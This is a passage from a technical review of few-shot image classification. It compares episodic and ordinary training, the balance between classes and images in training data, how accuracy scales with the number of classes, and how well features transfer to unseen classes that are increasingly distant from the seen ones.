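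These results show that an encoder trained on episodes can stay frozen, but not that ordinary classification training would produce equally good features. Raghu and colleagues concluded that training on specific tasks, as in MAML and ANIL, produces better features than alternatives such as ordinary classification. Luo and colleagues found the opposite, also with a four-layer network. With a nearest-centre head and five labelled images per class, the encoder trained by ordinary classification scored 67.9 per cent on miniImageNet, while MAML's encoder scored 58.9 per cent.

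Reusing features may also work less well when the new images come from another source. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant of MAML from work on rapid learning, did better than both MAML and ANIL on tasks from a different dataset.

### When practice makes the encoder worse

In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches. They trained an ordinary classifier on the seen classes, discarded its head, and continued training the encoder on episodes with a nearest-centre head based on cosine similarity. On miniImageNet, the episodic training raised 1-shot accuracy from 58.9 to 63.2 per cent and 5-shot accuracy from 77.8 to 79.3. On a random split of ImageNet with 800 seen and 200 unseen classes, a ResNet-50 improved from 86.1 to 89.7 per cent with one image per class but stayed at 96.1 with five. Episodic training therefore helps most when there are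 few labelled examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that with more examples, a simple average already locates the class centre well.

These scores are for the version of each encoder that did best on separate validation classes. With more training episodes, the encoder kept getting better at new tasks made from new images of the seen classes, but its accuracy on unseen classes could fall. Chen, Liu and colleagues call this class-level overfitting, and larger datasets did not remove it.

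They also trained an encoder on episodes without first training it as an ordinary classifier. The table compares it with the combined method on 5-way miniImageNet tasks.

| Training | Seen classes, 1-shot | Unseen classes, 1-shot | Seen classes, 5-shot | Unseen classes, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, then episodes | 86.4 | 63.3 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| Episodes only | 86.7 | 58.5 | 94.5 | 75.0 |

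The encoder trained on episodes alone was slightly better on the seen classes and about five points worse on the unseen ones. This resembles the second view's account of features that are too narrow, but here the ordinary classifier has the more general features. Training on episodes with the same form as the test evidently doesn't stop an encoder from specialising in its training classes.

The benefit of episodes also depended on how the classes were divided. On a version of tieredImageNet with 64 seen classes, episodes raised 1-shot accuracy by 1.5 points when the split followed themes and by 4.2 points when it was random. With all 351 seen classes, the gains were 0.8 and 2.8 points. Episodes thus help more when seen and unseen classes come from the same population, which may also explain the advantage of prototypical networks on the bird species. The smaller gains with 351 classes suggest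 that an ordinary classifier trained on more classes has less to learn from episodes.

In another experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained encoders on eight image datasets at once. Adding episodes raised accuracy on unseen classes from four of the datasets (from 76.9 to 89.4 per cent on Omniglot) and lowered it on those from the other four. On two datasets not used in training, accuracy fell by about ten points.

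### What special training still adds

*Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (Zeng, 2025) tries to reduce this overfitting. Its method builds the classifier for each new class as a weighted sum of shared vectors learned during the episodes. A penalty keeps these vectors nearly perpendicular, so that some can represent features that few of the seen classes need, such as colour when most of those classes differ in shape.

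With a ResNet-12, the method scores 66.9 per cent on miniImageNet with one labelled image per class and 82.5 with five. Zeng doesn't compare it with the self-distilled encoder of Tian and colleagues, which scored 64.8 and 82.1. On tieredImageNet the self-distilled encoder was slightly ahead, at 71.5 and 86.0 per cent against 71.0 and 85.7. Zeng's special training adds about two points in one test and makes almost no difference in the other three. The paper appeared in November 2025, but Zeng says the work was five years old by then, so it is weak evidence of what newer methods can do.

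Better training data can raise accuracy much more than a better training method. Luo and colleagues compared models on 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine datasets outside ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-12 trained on the 64 seen classes of miniImageNet scored 67.0 per cent with a nearest-centre head, and the best method restricted to the same classes scored 69.3. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 79.0, and CLIP, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, scored 83.0. Some of the improvement comes from larger networks, but differences of this size help explain why many researchers now start from a large pretrained model instead of refining the training on a small set of seen classes.

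Training in episodes also worked less well on large datasets. A prototypical network with a ResNet-50 encoder trained on all of ImageNet scored 68.4 per cent, more than ten points below the ordinary classifier. In another experiment, with a ResNet-18, the two methods did about equally well on small training sets, but the ordinary classifier did increasingly better than the prototypical network as the amount of data grew, even though both processed the same number of images. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because an ordinary classifier must separate all the classes at once, including very similar ones, whereas each episode contains only a few classes.

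## How many classes must be seen, and how many told apart

A collection of 38,400 images could hold 64 classes with 600 images each, or 640 classes with 60 images each. With more images per class, the encoder can learn how much each class varies, while with more classes it has to learn more distinctions, some of which will also be needed to tell the unseen classes apart. Accuracy also depends on how many unseen classes the head must tell apart, because each additional class is another one it could choose wrongly.

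### The chance of missing a feature

Suppose that one class in ten needs colour to be recognisable. If the seen classes are drawn independently from the population, the chance that none of L seen classes needs colour is 0.9^L, which is 35 per cent for 10 classes and 0.2 per cent for 60. Adding more images of the same 10 classes does not change the 35 per cent chance.

Rarer features take more seen classes to learn. If one class in a hundred needs a feature, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of 60 seen classes needs it, and it takes about 300 to bring this chance below 5 per cent. However, missing a rare feature does less harm, because few new classes need it. If a share p of all classes needs a feature, the chance that a new class needs it but none of L seen classes did is p(1 − p)^L. Going from 10 to 60 seen classes cuts this chance from 3.5 to 0.02 per cent for a feature that one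 class in ten needs, but only from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent for the feature that one in a hundred needs. The first few dozen classes should therefore bring large gains, followed by smaller gains that continue for a long time if many features are rare.

This simple model assumes that the encoder learns a feature as soon as one seen class needs it, however few images that class has. It also assumes that the encoder otherwise lacks the feature completely, which the third view disputes. Finally, it treats the need for a feature as a property of one class, but that need depends on which other classes are present. Colour matters much more for recognising lemons if limes are also in the collection. If an engineer picks 60 of 100 kinds at random, the chance of picking both lemons and limes is only 36 per cent.

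### More classes or more images of each

Experiments that hold the number of images constant can separate the two effects. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) noted that early studies of this kind had reached conflicting conclusions. One of them, *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016), trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on 125,000, 250,000 or 500,000 ImageNet images, using either all 1,000 classes with fewer images of each or fewer classes with 1,000 images of each. The choice made little difference. With 250,000 images, using fewer classes raised the object detection score from 52.5 to 54.8 but lowered accuracy on scenes from 46.7 to 45.7 per cent. With 125,000 or 500,000 images, all the differences were below one point.

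Huh and colleagues retrained the network on each new task, which can hide differences between encoders, as it did in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of losses. *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (Sbai, Couprie and Aubry, 2020) tested frozen encoders on unseen classes, assigning each image to the nearest class centre. The balance between the number of classes and the number of images per class had a major effect. The best results usually came from about 60 images per class, far fewer than most datasets contain. In a collection the size of miniImageNet's training set, that would mean 640 classes instead of 64. Sbai and colleagues suggest that the move to different datasets may have masked this effect in Huh and colleagues' study.

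Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested many more combinations in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on 1,000 to 100,000 ImageNet images from 2 to 1,000 randomly chosen classes, froze them, and fitted linear probes on six other datasets. For a given number of images, the best number of classes lay between the extremes. The table gives the error in per cent, with the best number of classes they tried in brackets.

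| Test dataset | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | 50,000 images, best number | 100,000 images, 1,000 classes | 100,000 images, best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2 | 26.2 (200) | 25.0 | 23.1 (500) |
| Aircraft models | 77.8 | 76.0 (200) | 75.2 | 73.7 (500) |
| Flowers | 34.1 | 32.7 (500) | 27.7 | 27.2 (500) |
| Indoor scenes | 57.5 | 54.1 (200) | 52.8 | 50.3 (200) |
| Human actions | 62.5 | 57.1 (100) | 54.7 | 51.5 (200) |
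| Dog breeds | 65.0 | 59.1 (200) | 54.7 | 52.0 (500) |

With 50,000 images, using 200 classes instead of 1,000 cut the error on dog breeds by almost six points. Doubling the number of images while keeping all 1,000 classes cut it by ten points. The exact number of classes mattered little within a reasonable range. On flowers, 296, 415 and 500 classes all gave errors between 32.1 and 32.7 per cent.

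Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper limit on the error. For K classes with n images each, and so N = K·n images in total, the limit is

A/√n + B/√K + C/√N + D

A, B, C and D depend on the training data and the new task, but not on K or n. The first two terms resemble the image term and the class term in Galanti and colleagues' bound. If N is fixed, the sum is smallest when K = (B/A)·√N. With four times as many images, it is therefore best to double both the number of classes and the number of images per class.

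To test this rule, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best ratio of classes to images per class from training sets of 5,000 images, then used it to choose the number of classes for 50,000 and 100,000 images. The resulting errors were at most 1.2 points above the best ones in the table, and sometimes lower. For ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million images, the rule gives about 650 to 1,450 classes, depending on the test dataset. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may thus be about right for its size, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

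The best results in the table come from encoders trained on 100 to 500 images per class, whereas Sbai and colleagues got their best results with about 60. Zhang and colleagues tested on different datasets, while Sbai and colleagues took their training classes and many of their test classes from ImageNet's larger collection. The difference would make sense if seeing many classes helps most with new classes from the same population, but the training methods and tests also differed.

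### The same images with finer labels

Another way to separate the effect of the classes from that of the images is to keep the images and change only their labels. Huh and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. Networks trained on the broad labels and then retrained on a new task scored 55.5 on object detection, down from 58.3 with the original labels, and 48.7 per cent on scene classification, down from 52.2. Networks that started from random weights scored 41.3 and 35.7, so the broad labels still gave about four fifths of the gain that the original labels gave.

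They also tested the features without retraining, by looking up an image's nearest neighbours. The encoder trained on 127 classes identified the original fine classes only about 15 per cent less accurately than one trained on all 1,000. But these fine classes were not strictly unseen, because the encoder had trained on their images under broader labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried the reverse, dividing a fixed set of images into more and more clusters and using the clusters as classes. The error on new datasets tended to fall as the number of clusters grew, and no intermediate number did best. This is some evidence that finer labels help even without more varied images.

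### Where the gains flatten

Huh and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond 127 classes when they relabelled a fixed set of images. When the number of images also grows, gains can continue well beyond that point. Sbai and colleagues trained one wide ResNet on 64 random classes from a large ImageNet collection and another on all 6,000. Accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet's unseen classes rose from 75.5 to 96.9 per cent. The second encoder was also trained on about 185 times as many images, so the additional classes can't explain all of the gain.

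Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, looked for the point where additional classes stop helping. In their task, a clustering algorithm sorts unlabeled images of new classes by their features into as many groups as there are new classes, and the most common class in each group becomes that group's label. They mainly used simple drawings of shapes, whose position and orientation they could control exactly.

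The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, from one experiment in which each class was a different orientation and the new orientations lay outside the range of the known ones.

| Known classes | 2 new classes | 6 new classes | 12 new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 48 | 26 |
| 4 | 91 | 72 | 60 |
| 8 | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| 12 | 100 | 99 | 81 |

Accuracy mostly levelled off at around eight known classes, though the rise was uneven. With seven known classes, for example, accuracy on 12 new ones was 65 per cent, lower than the 72 per cent with five. When the shapes changed gradually from squares to circles, accuracy stayed much lower and showed no clear plateau. Sarkar and colleagues think this harder task may need more known classes than they tried. In a test with bird photographs, accuracy was also generally higher with more known classes and fewer new ones.

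The early plateau probably reflects how simple the drawings are. The classes differ only in orientation, so once the encoder measures it accurately, training on more orientations adds little. Photographs of many kinds of object differ in far more ways. The encoder also started from ImageNet weights, so even the version with two known classes had already been trained on many others. And since all classes had the same number of images, adding classes also added images. The results therefore don't show that eight classes would be enough for other datasets.

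### From five classes to a hundred

The table also shows that new classes are harder to tell apart when there are more of them. With two known classes, accuracy fell from 84 per cent on two new classes to 26 per cent on twelve.

In the simplest model, the right class outscores each wrong class with probability 0.99, independently of the others. With k classes, the head labels an image correctly only if the right class outscores all k − 1 others, so accuracy is 0.99^(k−1). This is 96 per cent for 5 classes and 37 per cent for 100. A class-incremental system with a frozen encoder can therefore lose accuracy with every task without forgetting anything, because each task adds classes to tell apart.

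Real images vary in difficulty. For an image x, let C_x be the probability that its right class beats a rival drawn at random from the population. With a nearest-centre head, C_x is the share of other classes whose centres are further from f(x) than the right one. If the k − 1 rivals are independent draws, the right class beats them all with probability C_x^(k−1). Averaging over images gives

expected accuracy on k classes = average of C_x^(k−1)

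*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) derived this accuracy curve in an equivalent form. The derivation requires each class's score to be independent of the other classes. A nearest-centre head meets this condition because adding a class doesn't move the existing centres, but a linear probe usually doesn't, because training adjusts the weights for all the classes together.

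The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three hypothetical encoders. The average of C_x is 0.99 for each, so they are equally accurate on two classes.

| How C_x varies between images | 2 classes | 5 classes | 20 classes | 100 classes | 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for every image | 99 | 96 | 83 | 37 | 1 |
| 1 for half, 0.98 for the other half | 99 | 96 | 84 | 57 | 50 |
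| 1 for nine in ten, 0.9 for the rest | 99 | 97 | 91 | 90 | 90 |

In the third row, the mistakes fall on a few difficult images. As classes are added, the head soon gets nearly all of these wrong but still gets the easy ones right. In the first row, every image has a few wrong classes that can score higher than the right one, and a large enough set of classes will nearly always include one of them. For a given two-class accuracy, variation between images can only raise the expected accuracy on larger sets, so the simple calculation gives the worst case.

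### Predicting accuracy from fewer classes

After testing 40 unseen classes together, an engineer can calculate the average accuracy on smaller sets without refitting the head, as long as each class's score doesn't depend on which other classes are included. Suppose the right class for an image scores higher than 37 of the other 39. The head gets this image wrong in the 40-way task. But in a random 5-way task that includes the right class, the head gets it right if neither of the two higher-scoring classes is drawn, which has a probability of (35 × 34)/(39 × 38), or 80 per cent. Averaging these probabilities over all the images gives the 5-way accuracy.

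Predicting accuracy on more than 40 classes is harder. If an image's right class beats all 39 rivals, its C_x could be 1 or 0.98, since an image with a C_x of 0.98 would still win all 39 comparisons 45 per cent of the time. Wins and losses on the 40-way test alone aren't enough to tell these two cases apart. With 1,000 classes, though, the head would almost always get the image with a C_x of 1 right and the image with a C_x of 0.98 wrong.

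Zheng and colleagues estimate the distribution of C_x by fitting a flexible curve to the accuracies on smaller sets of classes. They tested the method on three classifiers of Telugu characters.

| Classifier | True accuracy, 100 classes | True accuracy, 400 classes | Predicted for 400 from 20 | Predicted for 400 from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| Logistic regression | 84.9 | 71.1 | 88.2 | 72.1 |
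| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 75.8 | 54.5 | 67.3 | 59.7 |

The deep network lost half a point when the number of classes quadrupled, while the support vector machine lost 21 points. Predictions from 100 classes were fairly good, but those from 20 were up to 17 points off. The theory requires a separate score for each class, which none of these classifiers has. All three also trained on the classes they had to recognise, so this is not a test of a frozen encoder.

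A second test on photographs of faces is closer to that case. It used a ready-made encoder and one labelled photograph for each of 1,672 people. Predictions from 100 people were typically off by 11 percentage points, and predictions from 400 people by 5. An older method by Kay and colleagues (2008), which smooths the scores of the wrong classes, did better, with errors of about 5 and 2 points.

*Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) combined the two kinds of information. Its method, CleaneX, uses a small neural network to estimate C_x from an image's scores, and trains it so that the resulting accuracies match those observed on smaller sets of classes. One test used 10 CIFAR-100 classes to predict accuracy on up to 100, with a frozen encoder trained on ImageNet and a nearest-centre head. CleaneX's errors were 18 per cent smaller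 than those of Zheng and colleagues' method and 7 per cent smaller than those of the older method. On the faces, the older method's errors were 38 per cent smaller than CleaneX's.

Much of the remaining error comes from the choice of the initial classes. The prediction will be too high if the ten happen to be unusually easy to tell apart, and usually also if the encoder was trained on them.

### What a 5-way score can tell

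The formula for the accuracy curve also implies that if 5-way accuracy is a, the expected accuracy on k > 5 classes from the same population lies between a^((k−1)/4) and a. Accuracy is at the lower limit when all images are equally difficult, and at the upper limit when, for each image, the right class either beats every rival or loses to every rival.

A 5-way accuracy of 96 per cent therefore implies an accuracy of 91 to 96 per cent on 10 classes, 36 to 96 per cent on 100, and 0.6 to 96 per cent on 500. With a 5-way accuracy of 75 per cent, similar to many of the miniImageNet scores in earlier sections, accuracy on 100 classes could be from almost zero to 75 per cent. A 5-way score is thus an upper bound on accuracy for larger tasks, but it gives almost no lower bound once there are hundreds of classes.

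The encoder that is more accurate on a small task may be less accurate on a large one. Suppose that C_x is 0.99 for every image with one encoder, while with another it is 1 for nine images in ten and 0.8 for the rest. The first encoder is more accurate on 5-way tasks, with 96 per cent against 94, but on 100-way tasks it gets only 37 per cent against the second's 90.

These limits also assume that the classes in the larger task are drawn at random. A catalogue of 300 bird species contains many more easily confused classes than 300 classes drawn from all of ImageNet, so accuracy on it could fall below even the lower limit.

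## How close the unseen classes are to the seen ones

New classes may resemble the training classes much less than randomly drawn classes would, for example when an encoder trained on animals has to recognise tools. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how much this reduces accuracy in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes once into random halves and once into man-made and natural things. For each split, they tested how well features learned on one part worked for the other.

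### Copying layers from one network to another

In the random division, each half had 500 classes and about 645,000 images. Yosinski and colleagues trained one eight-layer network, a version of AlexNet, on half A and another on half B. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and added new layers with random starting weights on top. They then trained the new layers on half B. With n = 7, only the last layer is new, so the network is a frozen encoder with a new linear head.

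Such a network can do worse than network B because the features from A are too specific to A's classes, or because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training and new layers may not adapt as well to frozen ones. To measure the second effect separately, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first n layers of network B as a control and retrained the rest on half B. The frozen layers already suit B's classes, so any loss in performance must come from separating them from the original layers above.

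Network B scored 62.5 per cent. The control matched it with one or two frozen layers, did worse with three to six (especially four and five), and nearly matched it again with seven. Using one or two layers from network A also barely lowered the score. Using three to five lowered it more, but most of that loss also appeared in the control. With six or seven, the control had nearly recovered but the network with A's layers had not, so most of the loss came from features that were too specific. The loss with seven frozen layers was about 8 percentage points.

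This is close to a transfer gap, except that network B trained only on the unseen classes rather than all 1,000. The true gap may be larger, because training on A's images also helps with B's classes. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network A and then trained the whole network on B. It beat network B by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 when they copied at least five layers. Longer training alone does not explain this, because a network that started from B's own layers and trained for equally long did not improve in the same way.

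### Man-made and natural things

Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes by theme into man-made and natural, using WordNet, the dictionary the classes come from. WordNet arranges concepts in a hierarchy, with 522 of the classes under artefacts and 410 under organisms. The researchers sorted the other 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and volcanoes with the natural ones. This gave 551 man-made classes and 449 natural ones.

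With seven frozen layers, the loss was 25 points, compared with 8 in the random division. The researchers measured each loss against a network trained on the same target classes, so the difference can't simply mean that one set of classes is harder than another. It probably doesn't come from separating adapted layers either, because that reduced performance only slightly at this depth in the random division.

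Features from the wrong theme were still far better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers kept random weights, and was close to chance with three or more. But the network with three random layers failed to train properly, and Yosinski and colleagues think other settings might do much better.

### Later networks

AlexNet's features were most specific in its sixth and seventh layers, which are large and connect every unit to every unit in the layer below. ResNets have no such layers below the head. They also have shortcut connections, and *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) cites findings that these keep a network from specialising too much in its training task. The 8 and 25 points therefore may not hold for newer encoders. Specialisation also doesn't always increase steadily with depth,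 since the best layer for new classes varied between the six networks that Dyballa and colleagues studied.

Besides the flower test, Dyballa and colleagues trained the same six networks to recognise 15 calligraphers from images of single Chinese characters, then tested them on five other calligraphers. Linear probes on the best layer scored 93 to 97 per cent on the new calligraphers and 95 to 99 per cent on the seen ones. On flowers, the probes had scored only 67 to 90 per cent. Features that distinguish 15 people's brushwork probably help distinguish five more people's, whereas the training photographs in the flower test included no flowers.

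The new calligraphers' features were less well grouped by class than the probes suggest. When a clustering algorithm grouped the images without labels, the match between its groups and the true classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.50 to 0.78 for new calligraphers and 0.80 to 0.97 for seen ones. For flowers it was at most 0.26. Even for closely related classes, a head may therefore need labelled examples to use what the encoder has learned.

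### Random and themed splits in few-shot benchmarks

Few-shot researchers have built the same contrast into their benchmarks. *TADAM* (2018) introduced FC-100, the themed counterpart of CIFAR-FS, to "minimize the information overlap". In the benchmark scores given earlier, with five labelled images per class, the frozen ResNet-12 with logistic regression scored 27 points lower on FC-100 than on CIFAR-FS, and MetaOptNet scored 29 points lower.

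*Meta-Generating Deep Attentive Metric for Few-shot Classification* (2020) attributes the difficulty of FC-100 to this smaller overlap between training and test classes. But the test classes may also be harder to tell apart. They make up four groups of five similar classes, so every 5-way task includes at least two classes from the same group. An average task has 2.1 same-group pairs, compared with 0.4 if the 20 test classes were a random sample of the 100. An encoder trained on all 100 classes would probably also do worse on FC-100 than on the other benchmark, so the drop of 27 points overstates the transfer gap. Testing such an encoder on both benchmarks would show by how much.

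Leroy and colleagues' themed split, which halved their score on unseen classes, was also based on FC-100. It had 60 seen classes, while their random split had 50, so training on fewer classes did not cause the lower score. But they made each split only once, so the choice of classes may have affected the result.

Scores are not always low when the seen and unseen classes come from separate categories. With five labelled images per class, Tian and colleagues' self-distilled encoder scored about four points higher on tieredImageNet, which separates classes this way, than on miniImageNet. But tieredImageNet has 351 seen classes, compared with 64 in miniImageNet. The extra classes and images may have more than offset the greater distance between seen and unseen classes, though the two datasets also have different test classes.

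### Five levels of distance

A split into two themes compares only near and far. Sariyildiz and colleagues built a benchmark with five levels of distance, ImageNet-CoG. The seen classes are the usual 1,000 from ImageNet, and the unseen ones come from the full collection of nearly 22,000 concepts. To compare two concepts, the researchers find the smallest WordNet category that contains both and calculate

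similarity(a, b) = 2·I(shared category) / (I(a) + I(b))

Here I(c) = −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of all concepts that fall under c. A narrow shared category therefore means high similarity. In a hypothetical hierarchy of 20,000 concepts, two single concepts have a similarity of 0.70 if their smallest shared category holds 20 concepts, 0.47 if it holds 200, and 0 if it holds all 20,000. An unseen class's closeness to the training set is its similarity to the most similar seen class.

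Sariyildiz and colleagues removed any concept that includes a seen class, such as "cat", since "tiger cat" is a seen class. They also removed concepts for people and concepts with too few images. They ranked the remaining 5,146 concepts by closeness to the seen classes and formed five levels of 1,000 classes each. Each level has about 1.1 million training images, nearly as many as ImageNet, so the number of classes and the amount of data explain little of the difference in scores.

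The researchers froze 31 ready-made encoders and trained one linear head for the seen classes and another for each level. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four encoders of similar size. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly.

| Encoder | Seen classes | Level 1 (nearest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (furthest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
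| ResNet-50, ordinary classifier | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 52.9 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50, DINO (no labels) | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

All but one of the 31 encoders became less accurate with each level. The exception, CLIP, scored half a point higher on level 4 than on level 3. The vision transformer beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by almost four points on the seen classes, but this lead had disappeared by level 5. CutMix beat the ordinary classifier on the seen classes but was already behind it at level 1.

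The size of the decline depends on the measure of distance. When Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked the same concepts by the similarity of their names and written descriptions, the more distant levels were noticeably easier. Some of the "unseen" classes may have appeared unlabeled in the training images, though the researchers think this hardly affects the results.

### Harder classes or worse features

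The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 24 points lower on level 5 than on the seen classes. Some of this drop could come from classes that are harder for any encoder, so Sariyildiz and colleagues also trained the whole network further on each level and compared it with the frozen encoder. The frozen encoder fell further behind the retrained network as the distance grew, so at least part of the drop occurs because the learned features transfer less well to more distant classes.

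Comparing the ordinary classifier with DINO gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline comes from learning with class labels. DINO was trained on the same images without labels, and its score fell 17 points between the seen classes and level 5, so that drop must come from harder classes, less familiar kinds of image, or both. The ordinary classifier's score fell about 7 points more, and 4 of those points were lost between the seen classes and level 1. Much of the harm from labels therefore appeared even on new classes that were close to the seen ones. The estimate is rough because the two encoders differ in more than their use of labels.

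The benefit of labelled training also depends on the number of labelled examples. With one image per class, the ordinary encoder scored far higher than DINO on the seen classes (45.0 per cent against 23.6) and higher at level 1 (25.9 against 19.8), but slightly lower at level 5 (12.2 against 12.6). When Sariyildiz and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of images per class, DINO took the lead at 64 images on level 1, at 32 on level 2, at 16 on levels 3 and 4, and at a single image on level 5. Labelled training is therefore most useful when the unseen classes are close to the seen ones and have few examples.

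### Directions between seen classes

The theory of Yoo and colleagues suggests why closeness matters. As described earlier, one training step in their two-layer network adds a learned part to its initial random features, and this part depends on directions between seen classes. The network trains on pairs of classes with a squared-error loss, and the direction from class j to class i is

β_ij = (sum of the inputs in class i − sum of the inputs in class j) / n

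where n is the number of training images. When the network is large and has a similarly large amount of training data, the main term of the learned part for a new input x is

c · Σ (β_ij·x) a_ij

The sum runs over all pairs of seen classes, a_ij is the random starting vector of head weights for the pair, and c is a positive constant. The remaining terms are powers of the same sum. With K seen classes, the β_ij span at most K − 1 dimensions, so 60 classes give the learned part at most 59 independent measurements of a new image, however many images each class has.

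If the only seen classes are cats and lorries, there is one direction β, pointing from lorries to cats. The average learned feature of an unseen class with mean input μ is then roughly c(β·μ)a, which is large if the class lies far along β in either direction. Yoo and colleagues call this property cohesion, because all the images of such a class get a strong common feature. Cohesion differs from a small CDNV, which depends on how much the features vary.

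Whether two unseen classes can be told apart depends on whether β·μ has the same sign for both. If it is 3 for tigers and −3 for buses, their learned features point in opposite directions. If it is 3 for tigers and 2 for wolves, both point towards cats. Yoo and colleagues measure separability by the negative of the inner product of the two average features, which is proportional to 9 for tigers and buses and to −6 for tigers and wolves. Doubling every alignment changes these to 36 and −24, so closer alignment with the seen classes makes tigers and buses easier to separate but tigers and wolves harder.

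The learned features for tigers and wolves point in the same direction, so a head that compares only directions could not tell them apart. A head that measures distances could still use the difference between 3 and 2. Adding dogs to the seen classes might solve the problem, because the features would then probably separate tigers from wolves along the direction from dogs to cats. The mechanism behind this failure resembles the supervision collapse that Doersch and colleagues saw when an encoder placed an unseen screw among buckeyes.

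In tests on artificial data, cohesion and separability mostly changed as predicted, and Yoo and colleagues report similar patterns in networks with more layers and training steps. The derivation covers only two layers and one training step, and they leave deeper networks and ordinary classification losses to future work.

### Cars, birds, products and clothes

Yoo and colleagues then trained ordinary ResNets on four datasets of real photographs and tested them only on unseen classes. The score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class. The table gives the scores for a ResNet-18 that started from random weights.

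| Trained on | Test: cars | Test: birds | Test: products | Test: clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 27.0 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 19.8 |
| Birds | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| Products | 17.5 | 9.8 | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Clothes | 14.2 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 47.9 |

Each column uses the same test classes, so the differences within it can't come from harder classes. Training on the same kind of object as the test classes always gave the best score in this table, and did so in 29 of the 32 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues made with various networks and training sets. The gain over the next-best training set was 17 points for clothes but less than three for birds. The training sets also differ in the number of images per class, from about 5 for products to 82 for cars.

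Similarity to the seen classes can be misleading when it is measured with the encoder's own features, as one exception shows. For each unseen class, Yoo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its mean feature vector and that of the closest seen class. In a ResNet-50 trained on birds from random weights, the median was very high, at 0.95 for unseen birds and 0.85 for cars, yet the encoder scored only 6.6 per cent on birds and 7.3 per cent on cars. It may have given nearly all images similar features, which would make every class look close to the seen ones without making any of them easier to recognise.

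Yoo and colleagues tested whether some unseen classes get pushed together. For each unseen class, they found the seen class that the network most often assigned it to. When several unseen classes shared a seen class, they kept only one of those unseen classes. The score was about two points higher on average than when they removed the same number of unseen classes at random, and it was higher in roughly four fifths of 64 comparisons. The theory predicts this, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism. Classes that a network mistakes for the same seen class probably look alike, and removing lookalikes would make the task easier for almost any encoder.

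### Adding related and unrelated classes

If the learned features depend only on directions between seen classes, adding related classes to the training set should help, and adding unrelated ones should make little difference. Yoo and colleagues added either the related ImageNet classes, such as vehicles for the car test, or all ImageNet classes, with as many images per class as the original dataset had.

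| Encoder | Training classes | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random start | Original only | 27.0 | 12.5 | 36.6 | 47.9 |
| | With related ImageNet classes | 44.9 | 13.9 | 36.8 | 47.8 |
| | With all ImageNet classes | 31.6 | 14.1 | 36.6 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, random start | Original only | 21.0 | 6.6 | 37.5 | 47.4 |
| | With related ImageNet classes | 31.7 | 6.6 | 38.3 | 49.9 |
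| | With all ImageNet classes | 32.9 | 9.7 | 37.3 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet start | Original only | 92.7 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 86.7 |
| | With related ImageNet classes | 92.5 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 87.4 |
| | With all ImageNet classes | 75.2 | 46.5 | 63.7 | 79.5 |

The car test with the ResNet-18 supports the theory most clearly. Related classes raised the score by 18 points, and including the rest of ImageNet removed most of the gain. In most of the other tests, related classes made little difference. The additional images may also explain part of the gain on cars, as well as part of the gain in another experiment, in which scores generally rose as Yoo and colleagues increased the share of each dataset's own classes used in training from 25 to 100 per cent.

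Yoo and colleagues conclude that adding all of ImageNet has no clear advantage over adding only the related classes. The results for the ResNet-50 that started from random weights are weaker support for this, since it scored best on cars, birds and clothes when the full set was added. The score for clothes varied widely between runs, but the improvement on birds, from 6.6 to 9.7 per cent, was more consistent. This network may have learned general visual features from the unrelated classes that it could not learn from the small bird dataset.

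The ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights had already learned from all of ImageNet, and training it on the full set together with the original classes lowered its scores on cars and birds by more than 17 points. The theory predicts that unrelated classes add little, but not that they do this much harm. The network may have adapted less to the fine differences between car models or bird species because it had to keep separating a thousand other classes.

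## Freezing the encoder after the first task

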